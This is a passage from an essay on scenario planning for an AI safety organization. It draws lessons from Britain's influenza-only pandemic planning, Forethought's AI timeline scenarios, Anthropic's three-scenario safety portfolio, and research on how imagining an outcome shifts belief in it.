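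An AI safety organization could easily repeat these mistakes on a smaller scale. If its staff spent 18 months modelling a 2029 scenario in detail, they would use up half the available time before testing anything. If the head of the short-timeline programme wrote the long-timeline scenario, that programme's projects would probably look useful in it. A two-page scenario by someone outside the programme largely avoids both problems, although it will miss some practical difficulties that a detailed model would reveal.

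### Britain's influenza plan

Before Covid-19, British governments had planned for a pandemic for years, but almost entirely for influenza. Their only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the official Covid-19 Inquiry, which she chairs, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2019 national risk assessment gave a "reasonable worst case" for each kind of outbreak:

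| Outbreak | People ill or injured | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 32.8 million | 820,000 |
| Another new infectious disease | 2,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios. The United Kingdom had recorded more than 225,000 deaths by June 2023, despite lockdowns and vaccines. The smaller scenario was based on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus much less transmissible than the one that causes Covid-19. Planners therefore had no scenario for a pandemic of any disease other than influenza. Hallett considers this a fundamental error because recent coronavirus outbreaks had made such a pandemic foreseeable.

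This was not strictly scenario capture. Planners believed that influenza was the most serious pandemic threat, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. If they had repeatedly stated their credences, the figures might have shown no unjustified drift. Their mistake was to assume that a plan for the most likely pandemic would work for the others. Because they took widespread illness for granted in the influenza scenario, they gave little thought to stopping an outbreak, and Britain had no contact-tracing system it could expand quickly. Spending an afternoon on a dangerous coronavirus scenario would not have built such a system, but someone would probably have asked whether one existed.

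Some people had seen the danger of using a single scenario. In a 2010 review of Britain's response to the 2009–2010 swine flu pandemic, Deirdre Hine warned that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. Katharine Hammond, who ran the office responsible for the risk assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her office "did not realistically have the capacity" for several pandemic scenarios. Her objection is partly fair. Full plans are expensive, and two of the inquiry's experts said it would be unreasonable to expect complete readiness for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19. But testing an existing plan against a second disease costs much less than writing a second plan.

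Hallett recommended that governments assess a wider range of scenarios, hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and reassess their strategy just as often. She said they should publish each exercise's findings within three months and an action plan within six. She also wanted them to use outside red teams regularly.

The UK government (2025) broadly agreed. It said its guidance already required departments to consider several scenarios, and it promised to make the variations more prominent. But it kept a single reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general capabilities, and it declined to write one emergency strategy for the whole country, which it thought would be unwieldy. Keeping a benchmark is defensible because officials need a figure to decide how much equipment to buy. However, busy departments may plan for the benchmark and read the variations only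 when they are audited.

Thousands of people then took part in Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise. In March 2026 the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the influenza strategy of 2011, drawing on early findings from the exercise. The full findings are due in winter 2026, much later than the three months Hallett recommended. The government now groups diseases by how they spread: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, or through carriers such as mosquitoes. It aims to have a tested response plan for each group, instead of planning for one disease.

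Grouping diseases by how they spread is a sensible way to choose a small number of scenarios, since two diseases that spread in the same way will need many of the same measures. An AI safety organization could likewise group futures by the work they would require. If the plan would be the same whether AI arrived in 2033 or 2038, the staff need only one scenario for both dates. They need two scenarios for 2029 if AI built by a company that year would require quite different work from AI built by a government.

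### Which work suits which timeline

Forethought offers something close to a set of test scenarios for AI. In a January 2026 research note, it asks what the world would look like if AI fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and which work would then matter most.

| Full automation by the end of | Expected situation | Work and spending favoured |
|---|---|---|
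| 2027 | A leading American company gets there first, progress then speeds up sharply, and governments have barely adapted | Direct work by experienced researchers and policymakers; detailed plans using existing techniques; investment in today's leading AI companies |
| 2035 | The United States probably leads, but China may; society has had a decade to get used to AI | Large grants to reduce the risk of AI taking over; outreach to students; support for politicians in junior offices |
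| 2045 | The United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower | Work on making the future go well if AI does not take over; a strong AI safety field in China |

Plans for different scenarios overlap considerably. Outreach to students would help by 2045 as well as by 2035, and a research community built for 2027 could turn to other problems if AI came late.

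To compare 2027 with 2035, Forethought multiplies how good the future would be without an AI takeover by how much a person could reduce the chance of one. Two of its researchers separately estimated how good that future would be. One estimate was 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027 and the other was 54% higher, mainly because they thought a very fast transition would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI came in 2027 for the earlier date to offer more leverage. Experienced researchers who can start now may well manage that, but funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend very large sums well in a year or two.

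The researchers warn that their ranking could have been different if they had made the same estimates on another day. Their conclusion that leverage depends on who is doing the work is more reliable. The invented organization's leverage of five for its short timeline is an average over 30 people with different skills. Someone who tests current models might do eight times as much good if AI comes by 2029 as if it comes later, while someone who runs a four-year fellowship might do less. During each quarterly test, staff could estimate their own leverage under that scenario, so managers would know whom to move if the credences changed.

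### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* divides the range of possible futures into three scenarios, according to how hard it will be to make AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing safety methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control AI that is much more capable than people.

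Anthropic said it would keep a portfolio of research covering the range of scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, it would concentrate on spreading AI's benefits and preventing misuse. In the intermediate one, it would look for risks and for safe ways to train models. In the pessimistic one, it would gather evidence that safety methods could not prevent disaster and warn the world's institutions so they could stop dangerous systems from being built. Anthropic said it should assume the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had enough evidence otherwise, because the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

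The essay did not give this working assumption a probability or an end date, or define how much evidence would be enough to change it. The stress-testing team that Evan Hubinger leads is the clearest sign that Anthropic put the portfolio into practice, because its job is to look for evidence of the pessimistic case. Anthropic does not seem to have published how it divides researchers or money among the three scenarios, or any schedule for reconsidering that division.

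Even Anthropic might find such a count difficult, because research into what happens inside a model could show that a safety method works or that it doesn't, and so belongs to all three scenarios. But a company that makes its money selling AI has a strong commercial reason to prefer the optimistic and intermediate scenarios. A yearly figure for the work that would matter only in the pessimistic one would help outsiders judge whether the portfolio really covers all three.

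### Does rotation waste expertise?

People who know a subject well are most useful when they keep working on it. If the invented organization moved ten of its 30 staff to a new scenario every year, and each needed three months to become useful again, it would lose about 8% of its work. The loss might be larger for someone who had spent years earning the trust of security staff at AI companies. This loss is a good argument against rotating people and a weaker one against replacing the main scenario, which would also move many of them to unfamiliar work.

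Quarterly tests largely avoid the problem because everyone keeps their job. They may make better use of specialists, since the person who tests current models is best placed to say which tests would still matter in 2045. But a specialist is likely to conclude that their own project is valuable in every scenario. To balance this, the coordinator could ask each project head to assess a colleague's project as well as their own.

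### Does rehearsing a scenario make it seem likelier?

An organization that rehearses several futures might just come to overestimate the probability of each, because imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did.

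Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found the same with personal events such as being arrested or winning a contest. They also asked some householders to imagine using cable television and told others about its benefits. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 20% of the second. These figures measure behavior rather than perceived probability, but they suggest that imagining something can have effects outside the laboratory.

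Whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely depends on how easy it is to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Spending equal time on each scenario may therefore not influence staff equally. They can easily picture AI arriving in 2029 at companies they already know, but a future in which it hasn't arrived by 2045 is much harder to imagine. The long-timeline scenario should be just as concrete, with particular laws, jobs and institutions, or rehearsing it could make it seem less likely.

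Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and concluded that people generally become more confident in a claim after treating it as true for the sake of a task. Rotating scenarios can partly counter this effect. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that people who had explained one outcome were less biased towards it if they also explained a plausible alternative.

Considering many alternatives can cause a different error. In research that Philip Tetlock published in 2005, experts who worked through detailed political scenarios tended to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Staff at the hypothetical organization should therefore give their credence in each of the three timelines on the same form, and the coordinator should return any form whose figures do not add up to 100%.

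Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes, often among students with little knowledge of the subject. One more afternoon spent on a scenario may hardly affect someone who has thought about AI timelines for years, but working within the 2029 scenario for 200 days a year could affect them much more. None of the experiments tested whether rotation prevents capture.

The organization could run its own small experiment. In one quarter, a coordinator randomly assigns 15 staff to rehearse the short timeline and 15 to rehearse the long one, then compares their private credences before the exercise with those a month later. If individual answers vary by about 7 percentage points between rounds for no particular reason, the difference between the groups' average changes has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The organization could then detect an effect of five or six points, but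 probably not one of two. The groups swap scenarios the next quarter, so everyone rehearses both. If credence in the 2029 scenario rises noticeably more among those who have just rehearsed it, managers should not use credences collected soon after an exercise to decide how many people work on that scenario.
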